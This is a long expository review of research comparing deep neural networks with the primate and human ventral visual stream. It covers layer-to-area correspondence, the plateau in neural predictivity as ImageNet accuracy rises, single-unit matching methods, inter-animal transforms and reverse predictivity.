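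This argument assumes that few sets of features are good enough for the task, which the experiment supports only in part. If many sets would serve equally well, a brain and a network could solve the same task with quite different features. The correlations suggest that, among small networks built from filters, thresholds, pooling and normalisation, good recognisers tend to resemble IT. But the networks left about half of the explainable variance unexplained, and the features might also be useful for many tasks besides recognition.

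### Networks from computer vision

If the goal-driven argument is right, networks that engineers built only to label photographs should also predict IT. Cadieu and colleagues tested two such networks, one published by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues in 2012 and the other by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2013. Both had set records in a contest for labelling photographs. The test used 1,960 pictures, with seven categories, seven objects in each category, and 40 pictures of each object. Both networks predicted the IT sites better than HMO did, which is good evidence that the 2014 result did not depend on one laboratory's way of building networks.

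When Cadieu and colleagues matched network units to IT sites in number and noise, only the Zeiler and Fergus network made an object's category as easy for a classifier to read as the sites did. A sample of IT is easier to match than a whole animal or person. People averaged 85% correct on the task and the networks 77%, even though people had not seen the labelled examples used to train the networks' classifiers.

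Good recognition and good prediction of IT responses did not always go together in this study. The Zeiler and Fergus network rivalled IT at recognition but failed to explain more than 40% of the explainable variance in its responses. The V4 sites were much worse than the networks at recognition, yet they predicted IT about as well. V4 and the networks also differed somewhat in which IT sites they predicted well. Across the IT sites, prediction scores correlated at 0.96 between the two engineers' networks and 0.74 between HMO and the Zeiler and Fergus network, but only 0.48 between V4 and the Zeiler and Fergus network. The networks seem to capture much the same part of IT's responses, while V4 captures a partly different one. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that V4 may share ongoing activity with IT that is unrelated to the picture.

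Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA for their main comparison of 37 sets of model features with IT, based on 96 colour pictures of isolated objects. The monkey data came from recordings of cells, and the human data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For human IT, the noise ceiling was a rank correlation between 0.26 and 0.48. The best single score among 27 older models was 0.14, for a version of HMAX, and all 27 combined reached 0.17. Krizhevsky's network had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The seventh of its eight layers scored 0.24, and the first scored 0.03.

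The older models grouped human faces together, since the faces in the pictures looked alike, but unlike IT, they did not group human faces with animal faces or separate living things from objects. Even Krizhevsky's network did both less strongly than IT. To reach the noise ceiling, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained classifiers for living things, faces and bodies on the network's seventh layer, using a separate set of 884 pictures. They then fitted a weight for each classifier and each layer to the human data. This combination scored 0.38 for human IT and 0.40 for monkey IT on pictures held out from the fitting. The network therefore had the features needed to match IT, but they had to be reweighted.

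The title of their paper attributes the difference to training with labels, but the comparison can't establish this on its own, because Krizhevsky's network was also deeper and larger than most of its rivals. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016) criticizes the image set because it contained few pictures, all frontal views, and so couldn't test how IT copes with changes of viewpoint.

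### Do layers match areas in order?

The V4 result suggested that a network's layers might line up with the areas of the ventral stream. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, tested this across the human visual cortex with fMRI recordings from one person. For each of 25,915 voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, they fitted a ridge regression to predict its response from each layer of an eight-layer network, using 1,750 greyscale photographs. They then assigned each voxel to the layer with the smallest error on held-out photographs, and kept only the 13% of voxels that at least one layer predicted better than chance.

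The average best layer was 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for the lateral occipital complex, a human area that responds to objects. This is the expected order, though V1 and V2 are only half a layer apart. By comparing the predictions with the activity in these four areas, Güçlü and van Gerven could also always identify which of 120 photographs the person had seen, and still could when they enlarged the set to 1,870.

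Other researchers have found the same order, with fMRI in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) and with electrodes in *Brain2GAN* (2024). *STSBench* (2026) still includes it as an established result in its survey of earlier work.

The older theories were strongest in V1, which a bank of edge detectors known as Gabor filters already described fairly well. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, recorded from 166 single neurons in two macaques that viewed photographs and synthetic textures. They predicted the responses from each of the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19, a network trained to label photographs. The fifth layer did best, accounting for 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 45.6% for the Gabor filters and 16.3% for a classical model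 with a single filter per neuron. A network fitted directly to the V1 data reached 49.8%, but only with the whole data set, while VGG-19 did as well with a fifth of it.

The gain over Gabor filters in V1 is much smaller than the gain in IT. Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 does more processing than the standard picture allows, because the best models needed at least four nonlinear steps. It is still unclear how many steps V1 needs, and *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes models of mouse and monkey V1 with only two layers.

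Cadena and colleagues also showed that a layer can match a visual area because its units and the area's neurons cover similar amounts of the image. Units in later layers cover larger parts of the image, as neurons in later areas do. When the team enlarged or shrank the pictures given to the network, the best layer shifted towards the one whose units covered about as much of the image as V1 neurons do. The fifth layer at the original size still scored highest, but an earlier layer with smaller pictures came close. Some of the order that Güçlü and van Gerven found could likewise come from the sizes of the regions that units cover.

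The V1 result is also relevant to the goal-driven argument. V1 serves many purposes besides recognising objects, as Cadena and colleagues point out, yet a network trained only to label objects predicts it well. They note that engineers have found the features these networks learn useful for many other visual tasks. A network may therefore predict an area well because its features are generally useful, even if the two don't share a goal.

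### Putting brain activity into the network

If a layer does the same job as a brain area, activity from that area should be able to take the layer's place. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested this in VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19. They used seven-eighths of the images to fit a linear map from the brain recordings to one layer's activations. For each remaining image, they converted the brain's response into activations, inserted these into the layer, and ran the rest of the network, which never received the image. If the person had been looking at a horse, the network should answer "horse".

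Sexton and Love did this with two sets of human fMRI data and with Majaj and colleagues' recordings from monkey V4 and IT. The objects shown to the monkeys didn't fit the network's labels well, so they scored the monkey data by how closely the network's output matched its output for the picture itself. In all three data sets, every region worked best with a late layer, including V1 in the human data. When they ran the usual regression on the monkey recordings with the same network, they found the familiar order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT.

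Regression scores a layer on how well it predicts all of an area's responses to images, and most of V4's responses follow fairly simple properties of the picture. The insertion test measures only the part of the activity that can push the network towards the right answer, which may be small. Sexton and Love think that this part reaches the early areas from IT through feedback connections. In the monkey data, they tested whether past activity in V4 helped to predict activity in IT, and vice versa. For spike counts, the influence ran first from V4 to IT, but for the information that drove the network, it ran first from IT to V4. The fMRI study *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* (2024) is consistent with this, since it found both the usual order of layers and signals about high-level features in early areas.

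The method may favour late layers when the brain data are limited. An early layer of this version of VGG-16 has more than 260,000 units, but a linear map from 128 V4 sites can produce patterns that vary in at most 128 independent directions. That may be too few to rebuild an early layer but enough to carry a rough category to a late one. With rich enough data, the test has no built-in bias against early layers. When Sexton and Love replaced the brain data with the pictures themselves, reduced to 1,200 numbers each, the earliest layers worked best. They also added noise to the activations and found that later layers reduced it instead of amplifying it.

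They answer the remaining worry by saying that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to show it. That is fair, but it also limits their own conclusion. The experiment shows that early areas carry some information about categories, and that nobody has yet successfully substituted V4 recordings for a middle layer. It doesn't show that V1 plays the same role as a late layer. The familiar order still holds for which layer best predicts each area's responses, but that is a weaker claim than that layers and areas play the same role in recognition.

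The order also depends on the network. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) rated 29 networks on how well their layers lined up with human visual areas, predicting brain activity from units and vice versa. Networks that sent signals along a single path from one layer to the next lined up better than those with more elaborate wiring, and the networks that recognised images most accurately tended to line up worse.

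## Do networks that recognise objects better also predict neurons better?

In 2014, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict IT better. The link held for a while, and had it lasted, better image classifiers would have kept giving neuroscientists better models of IT. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, cite an early analysis of networks on Brain-Score in which accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.92. Even then, the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, recalls hearing DiCarlo remark around 2018 that newer networks seemed to match the brain less well.

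Researchers have since tested the link with hundreds of networks. They agree that, past some level, higher accuracy no longer reliably means better prediction of IT neurons, but they disagree on whether prediction then levels off or gets worse.

### Where the trend turns

Object recognition is usually measured on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. A network's accuracy is normally the share of new photographs for which its first choice of label is right. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared this accuracy with how well the networks on Brain-Score predicted Majaj and colleagues' recordings from IT. Prediction improved with accuracy up to about 70%, where the networks explained about half of the variance in IT, and declined as accuracy rose further.

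Some decline was bound to appear, because any network more accurate than the one that predicts IT best must predict IT less well, and the trend lines in this analysis run through the best networks only. Such a line would drop after its peak even if the scores were random. The decline is therefore evidence of a real trend only if it is larger than the ordinary scatter between networks or recurs in other data.

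The second comparison used recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys, which Linsley and colleagues had analysed in 2023. Each monkey saw 14 photographs and looked at many points on each one (a 16-by-16 grid for one animal and a 7-by-7 grid for the other), which let the researchers map which parts of a photograph made a neuron fire. They compared about 370 networks from TIMM, a public library of image networks. On a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph, 111 of the networks were as accurate as people and four were better. Predictions of the IT neurons improved with accuracy up to a network called TResNet and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a less accurate network from 2019.

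The 2023 analysis of 135 networks also gives an idea of the size of the fall. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%, so the most accurate networks had lost only the recent gains in neural prediction.

Fourteen photographs per monkey are weak evidence for a general claim about IT, and all 95 neurons came from patches of IT that respond strongly to faces. But Linsley and colleagues also tested 104 networks on three separate sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score and found that predictions of neurons got worse as accuracy rose, so a quirk of one small data set can't explain the decline.

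The third comparison used people's judgements instead of neural recordings. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object in it. For each network, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced its answer and correlated this map with the human one. Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained network, which is trained to keep its answer when someone makes tiny changes to an image to mislead it. This network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks agreed with people less.

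### A fall or a plateau?

The networks in these comparisons differed in size, design and training data all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these affected their scores. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks. The networks varied in size, and their training data ranged from one photograph per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, which has 1.5 million photographs in everyday categories. They scored the networks on Brain-Score data from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on a behavioural test that compares which objects a network and a primate confuse.

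The more computing they spent on training, the better both scores became, but the curves that fit the results have different limits:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. By these formulas, a network trained with 10¹⁹ operations scores about 0.42 on the neural data and 0.39 on behaviour. Ten times as many operations raise the neural score only to 0.44 but the behavioural score to 0.47. With still more computing, the neural score cannot exceed 0.48, while the behavioural score approaches a perfect score.

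The limit of 1 for behaviour is an uncertain forecast. The formula reaches 0.9 only at about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The difference within the tested range is better supported. They found it again in networks trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph.

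This is awkward for the goal-driven argument, because the networks' mistakes became more like those of primates while their predictions of neurons barely improved. It also complicates the ClickMe result, in which better networks became less like people. The two tests measure different things, so a network can confuse the same objects as a person while relying on different parts of the picture.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight data sets. Three were recorded with electrodes in monkeys, and five were recorded in people with fMRI or with EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the head. In all eight, prediction improved with more computing and more training photographs, then levelled off. Network design mattered a good deal when there were few training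 photographs, but less as the number grew.

Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, they found that prediction averaged over the eight data sets still rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. These correlations don't rule out a fall above 70% accuracy, because a steep rise between 40% and 70% could produce a high correlation even if scores fell afterwards. Stronger evidence against a general fall comes from twelve ready-made networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, that they kept out of the curve fitting. These networks followed the curves fitted to the smaller networks, and those curves level off without falling.

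The evidence is therefore stronger for a plateau than for a fall. The plateau appears in networks that one team trained under controlled conditions and in eight data sets, while the fall depends more on which networks and recordings one compares. Either way, above roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet, differences in accuracy between networks are a poor guide to which will predict IT better.

### How close the networks are

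The plateau also means that very different networks get nearly the same score. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine designs with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million weights. They used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people who looked at 62 pictures.

Storrs and colleagues scored each network with random weights and again after training on ImageNet. They scored both versions with and without fitting, which meant adjusting the strength of 100 patterns of activation in each layer, and then of the layers themselves, to match the brain data. They always tested the fitted networks on people and pictures not used in the fitting. On average, random networks whose patterns had not been adjusted explained 12% of the explainable variance. Training or fitting alone raised this to about a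 fifth, and the two together raised it to 48%. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives networks many of the features that matter in IT, but not in the proportions that the brain uses.

Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people differ from one another, but after fitting, none did. Deeper networks were no better than shallow ones, and there was no significant link between accuracy and the match to IT. The lack of a significant link is weak evidence on its own, because with nine networks an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, and the correlation after fitting was 0.32. The brain data were also noisy, so a real but modest advantage for one network could easily have gone unnoticed.

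*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared a larger set of 224 networks, selected to isolate the effects of particular differences between them. Many predicted the brain about equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the usual methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

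In V1, a model that predates deep learning can match the brain at least as well as modern networks do. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026), a talk given in May 2026, compared modern networks with HMAX, the hand-built model that HMO had easily beaten in IT in 2014. The comparison used fMRI responses in the V1 of eight people to 515 photographs. HMAX had the highest RSA score, and when each voxel had to be paired with a single unit, it was statistically level with the best network. The most modern networks were no better than HMAX at matching V1, and some were worse, although they were better models of IT.

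The result is more striking because the researchers picked each model's best layer, which usually favours networks with many layers. But it concerns fMRI voxels, not single neurons, and plain RSA can't reweight a network's features. When Storrs and colleagues did reweight them, several of their networks matched V1 about as well as one person's brain matched another's. Cadena and colleagues' trained network also predicted single V1 neurons slightly better than edge detectors did. The HMAX result therefore shows that deep networks' advantage in V1 is small enough to vanish with a change of measure, but not that they lack the right features.

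Recognition accuracy is generally a poorer guide to how well a network predicts neurons in early visual areas. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2024) reports that, across the networks on Brain-Score, accuracy predicts how closely a network matches human recognition but not how well it predicts neurons in V1 or V2. Among networks trained on ImageNet, Gokce and colleagues did find positive correlations of 0.38 in V1 and 0.53 in V2, compared with 0.83 in IT. Their set includes networks that were trained on very few photographs and could hardly recognise anything, which probably strengthens the correlations.

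### Why accuracy stops helping

Linsley, Feng and Serre think the most accurate networks succeed with visual strategies that primates don't use. For example, a network can learn that a certain background or watermark tends to go with a certain label. This improves its accuracy on ImageNet but not its match to a monkey's neurons. The recordings that mapped which parts of a photograph drive a neuron showed that the IT neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that tend to appear with faces. In a highly accurate network, the units that best fitted these neurons responded strongly to the background.

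Linsley and colleagues tested this idea by retraining six networks with a "neural harmonizer", which adds a penalty when the pixels that influence a network's answer differ from the ones people marked in ClickMe. The harmonised networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings (two areas in one monkey and one in the other). This is good evidence that training, and not just architecture, limited how well the ordinary networks predicted neurons. But the penalty trains a network to rely on particular parts of an image, and these recordings measure which parts of a photograph excite a neuron, so the gain may be smaller in standard recordings, where each picture appears in one position.

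Changing the training data or the objective hasn't removed the plateau, although some training data work worse than others. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits hardly improved brain scores, and that training on photographs of places did less well than training on a similar number of general photographs. But switching between ImageNet and EcoSet moved the estimated plateau only between 0.46 and 0.48. In the 2026 study, a network trained on video and a model trained on images together with text scored about as well overall as an ordinary classifier. However, the test pictures were all still photographs, so they were a poor test of any advantage from training on video.

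The 2026 study also tested the most direct remedy, training the network on brain recordings as well as labels. This raised the average score of a small vision transformer (a design that splits a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine) only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, and lowered its recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain was real, since it usually carried over to recordings from other data sets and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which response went with which picture.

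Using more pictures to fit the map from the network to the brain helped much more. Gokce and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied only the number of pictures used to find the regression weights. The score, a correlation corrected for noise, rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. The table gives their scores with all the available pictures and the limits their fitted curves approach.

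| Recordings | Pictures for fitting, per animal or person | Score | Limit of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1, V4 and IT, electrodes | 22,248 | 0.80 | above 0.9 |
| Human fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | about 9,000 | 0.69 | about 0.8 |
| Human fMRI, THINGS | 8,640 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Human MEG, THINGS | 22,248 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Human EEG, first THINGS set | 22,248 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Human EEG, second THINGS set | 16,540 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

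The limits of 1.0 come from the noisier recordings and mean little in practice. For the first EEG set, the gap between the score and its limit is proportional to the number of pictures raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving the gap would take about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many pictures. The monkey result is more informative, because a correlation of 0.80 corresponds to about 64% of the explainable variance and the curve is still rising. Some of the variance that researchers thought the networks could not explain may have gone unexplained only because the regressions were fitted on two or three thousand pictures.

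A shortage of pictures explains why scores are low better than it explains why they are flat. The plateau also appears in the monkey recordings with 22,248 pictures, so the shortage can't be its only cause. A longer fit also makes it easier for any network with a rich enough set of features to score well, which again raises Conwell and colleagues' worry that the measure can't distinguish between good models.

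One reason better recognition might not bring better prediction is that the networks share the features that matter for the prediction score. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced each network to fewer than ten activation patterns, those most common to all the networks. This had little effect on its similarity to human fMRI data. If a few shared patterns account for most of the score, almost any well-trained network will score about as well, and further training will barely change the score. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) likewise cites evidence that structure shared across networks matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one network.

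A plateau produced this way would not show that the networks are equally good models, and a harder test might still separate them. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading networks seemed to predict neurons equally well until researchers used them to design images that would control the neurons' firing.

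## Do single units correspond to single neurons?

A high regression score means that a weighted sum of all the units in a layer predicts a neuron's responses well. Even a perfect score doesn't show that any single unit in the network behaves like the neuron.

### Why a weighted sum can't tell

Suppose two features of a picture, f₁ and f₂, vary independently and with equal variance across pictures. A neuron's response is f₁ + f₂. Network A has one unit for each feature. Network B has one unit for their sum and one for their difference.

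| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Weights that reproduce the neuron | Sum of squared weights | Highest correlation of one unit with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | f₁ | f₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Network B | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ − f₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary least squares predicts the neuron's responses perfectly from either network, although only B has a unit that responds as the neuron does. The two fits would remain equally good with more pictures, because each network's units are weighted sums of the other's.

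Ridge regression does treat the two networks differently. Its penalty is α times the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty for the exact solution is 2α in network A and α in network B. If f₁² and f₂² each sum to 100 over the fitting pictures and α is 100, ridge shrinks A's two weights from 1 to 0.50 and B's weight from 1 to 0.67. B's prediction is therefore closer in size to the neuron's actual response. Both predictions are still proportional to that response, so both have a correlation of 1 with it.

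B's smaller penalty comes from the scale of its units, not from its matching unit. B's units vary more than A's by a factor of √2. If we divide them by √2 to put both sets on the same scale, predicting the neuron takes a weight of √2 on B's first unit, and the squared weights sum to 2, just as in A. Ridge regression gives the same predictions from a set of units and from any rotation of it, meaning a new set that recombines the old units without stretching them. To learn about single units, we need a measure that changes when the units are rotated.

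### Pairing each site with one unit

The simplest such measure matches each site to the one unit that behaves most like it. Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, did this for 14 networks. They used the recordings of responses to the rendered objects, with 88 sites in V4, 168 in IT and 2,560 pictures. For each site, they searched all the layers of a network for the unit whose activations correlated best with the site's responses. A network's score was the median of these best correlations across sites.

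One of the best networks, NASNet-large, scored 0.62 in V4 and 0.43 in IT. A typical best unit therefore accounted for about 39% of the variance at a V4 site and 19% at an IT site. Regression gave higher scores overall.

By my rough estimate, chance contributes little to the good matches, even though the search covers millions of units. Among ten million units with purely random responses, the best would correlate with a given site at only about 0.10 over 2,560 pictures.

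A larger worry is that Arend and colleagues chose the pairs and scored them on the same pictures, which favours networks with more units to choose from. They checked this in one fairly small network, AlexNet. Its scores on pictures not used for matching levelled off as they added matching pictures, so 2,560 pictures were probably enough for that network.

In the test most relevant to the example above, they took the layer that best matched each area, mixed its filters together with a random rotation, and searched again for matching units. A rotation preserves the information in the layer, and ordinary regression would give the rotated layer the same score. The single-unit match was noticeably lower after the rotation, so a network divides information among its units in somewhat the same way as the recording sites do.

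The matched units also encoded object category in partly the same way as IT. Arend and colleagues trained a classifier to read an object's category from the matched units alone, then tested it on recordings from IT. It named the right category 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

All these matches are with multi-unit sites, each probably picking up one to three cells, and a unit that matches a site's summed spikes may not match any one of its cells.

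*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared network units with single neurons, using the responses of 159 neurons to 2,100 pictures of faces. The neurons were recorded in a part of IT that responds strongly to faces. The network, a β-VAE, learns without labels by compressing each picture into the activations of a small number of units and rebuilding the picture from them. A penalty in training encourages the units to vary independently. Units trained this way often track one recognisable property, such as age or gender.

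Single β-VAE units corresponded to single neurons more closely than units from the rival models did, including networks trained to classify faces. This is better evidence for a match with neurons than the site data. But it comes from one small region and one kind of picture, cropped faces, which a small number of properties can describe much better than they can describe photographs in general.

### Soft matching and preferred axes

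Picking the best unit for each site has two weaknesses. One unit can serve for many sites, and units that resemble no site cost the network nothing. Strict one-to-one matching avoids both, but it needs equal numbers of units and sites. Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams proposed a compromise in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). Every unit gets an equal share of weight to distribute over the sites, and every site must receive an equal total. The score is the largest possible value of

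Σ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and site j, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that links them. With Nₓ units and N_y sites, each unit's weights add up to 1/Nₓ and each site's add up to 1/N_y.

Suppose four units correlate with site 1 at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and with site 2 at 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Soft matching uses the best arrangement, which links the first two units to site 1 and the other two to site 2, so the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.6. Picking the best unit for each site would give (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. Soft matching gives the lower score because it must also match the fourth unit, which resembles neither site.

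Khosla and colleagues used measures like this to ask whether brains and networks share preferred axes, meaning that the particular tuning of their units isn't arbitrary. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reports that they found axes that converge across biological and artificial systems. In a familiar example, the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects develop edge-detecting units like the neurons in V1, although many recombinations of those units would carry the same information.

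The threshold that networks apply to each unit is one likely reason. Suppose a picture has f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −1. Network A's threshold turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the information about f₂ is lost. In network B the same picture gives (0, 2), which the threshold leaves unchanged, so B keeps both features. The two networks carried the same information before the threshold but not after it, so training can favour one arrangement of units over another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues more generally that the constraints of the task produce the preferred axes.

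The strength of the preference varies between systems. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) looked for preferred axes in the activations passed between the layers of language models, where no threshold acts on single units, and found only subtle ones. It contrasts these models with human sensory cortex and convolutional networks, where the existing units come much closer to the best alignment that any recombination of them could achieve.

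### Few weights, none of them negative

Regression with restricted weights falls between matching single units and free regression. A lasso penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, sets most of them to exactly zero. In the example, once the units in both networks are scaled to vary by the same amount, A's weights add up to 2 and B's to 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for B, the network with the matching unit.

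Researchers can also forbid negative weights. Predicting a neuron that responds as f₁ − f₂ requires a weight of −1 on network A's second unit. Without negative weights, the best prediction uses f₁ alone and correlates with the neuron at 0.71. But with two positive weights, A can still reproduce the neuron that responds as f₁ + f₂.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selectivity*, applied both restrictions to human fMRI data. In a network trained without labels, they found units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. Those units alone predicted responses well in the brain regions with the same preferences, which suggests that the network's specialised units and the brain's specialised regions have something in common.

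*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, published in 2026, challenges this. The paper compares fits that exclude all category-selective units with fits that use only those units, and concludes that the units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of the face, body and place regions. The units also lacked the stable pattern of responses that those regions show. If other units predict a face region just as well, a good prediction from face units is weak evidence that they correspond to that region.

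### Two animals don't match one-to-one either

The estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two between people, and even the number of areas that researchers can identify by their function varies. If a neuron in one monkey has no exact match in another, then requiring a network to contain an exact match sets a standard that a second monkey would not meet.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, use mappings between animals to decide how strict a comparison between networks and brains should be. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. Pairing neurons one-to-one is stricter than linear regression, because every such pairing is a linear map but most linear maps aren't pairings. If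 pairing predicted other animals' responses as well as regression does, the class would contain only pairings. Under their approach, researchers then use the same class to map networks to brains and brains to networks.

Nobody can yet search all possible functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of known methods. They began with simulated "animals", which were copies of one network trained from different random starting weights and with the training pictures in a different order. Here they could record every unit they wanted, for 10,000 pictures. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well. The trouble came from the activation function, a smooth version of the usual threshold. Before it, the copies' activations were close to linearly related, and after it they were less so. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the function, applied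 a linear map, and applied the function again:

ŷ = g(W g⁻¹(x) + b), with g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

where x holds one copy's activations, ŷ is the prediction for the other copy, and W and b are the fitted weights and constants. This "zippering" transform predicted much better than ridge regression. A far more flexible seven-layer network, fitted to a million pictures, did hardly any better, so zippering is probably close to the best achievable. Soft matching did worst, although the simulated animals had learned the same task with the same design.

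A good method should also tell areas apart. For the responses of one animal's area, Thobani and colleagues computed

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a method gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.5. A stricter method might find everything dissimilar, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, and score only 0.125. This is why soft matching scored worse than regression. It rated the same layer in two copies as dissimilar, which left little room for other layers to look more so.

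The results were similar in real brains. In recordings from 31 mice that watched 118 stimuli, soft matching was worst at predicting a new mouse's responses, linear regression did substantially better, and an approximate form of zippering did better still. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, ridge regression performed best, and zippering gave no clear gain. Sparse regression reduced both accuracy and the ability to tell areas apart, whether or not negative weights were allowed.

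The simulated result is the most convincing evidence against one-to-one matching, because nothing was missing from the recordings. The mouse result is weaker because electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the neurons in each area. Even if every neuron had a partner, that partner would usually go unrecorded, and soft matching would score badly. fMRI can't settle the question because each voxel pools so many neurons. The score s is higher for methods that distinguish V1 from V4, but those methods may not distinguish a network with the right mechanism from one with the wrong mechanism.

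Thobani and colleagues still allow for preferred axes. They expect the true class to lie between soft matching and zippering, with linear maps that can mix some groups of neurons but not others. This is still a hypothesis, and estimating such a class will take more animals, neurons and pictures than current data sets have.

### As close as another brain

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* sets a standard for models by comparing animals with one another. Researchers choose a measure and compute it for every pair of animals, then for the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of values and the model isn't systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

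On Majaj and colleagues' recordings from IT, networks already reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. The authors take this to mean that the data set has little value left as a test and that researchers need harder ones. By this standard, the networks look much closer to IT than they do by the usual measure, on which they account for half the explainable variance.

With few animals, a network can easily pass a test of whether it matches one animal's brain as well as another animal's brain does. Two monkeys give at most two brain-to-brain values and two model-to-brain values. Even if both model values are worse than both brain values, a two-sided rank-sum test can't give a p-value below one in three, so it would never detect a difference. The result also depends on the measure used. A network could predict IT responses as well as a second monkey does and still have many units that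 no monkey's neurons resemble.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Muzellec and Kar (2025) looked for such units in their study *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. They reversed the usual regression, using the recorded sites to predict each of the network's units. The usual score is called forward predictivity, and reverse predictivity is the share of a unit's variance that the sites can predict.

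The monkeys saw 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of ten objects, including a bear, a face, a car and a chair, against varied backgrounds. *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (York University, 2026) reports that the researchers also used 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same 1,320 pictures, reports recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques.

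Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the variance in the IT responses. The IT sites predicted the networks' units much less well, and many units hardly at all. Muzellec and Kar found that prediction between the two monkeys' sites, by contrast, was about equally good in both directions. They conclude that the networks contain "biologically inaccessible dimensions".

They call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the rest "unique". To test whether the difference matters for recognition, they used 45 tasks, one for each pair of the ten objects, in which the viewer must choose between the two. Eighty people and the monkeys did the tasks. In the conference abstract, the 10% of units that IT predicted best were significantly better than the 10% it predicted worst at predicting which pictures people and monkeys got right. The asymmetry appeared in four different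 network designs, from AlexNet to a vision transformer.

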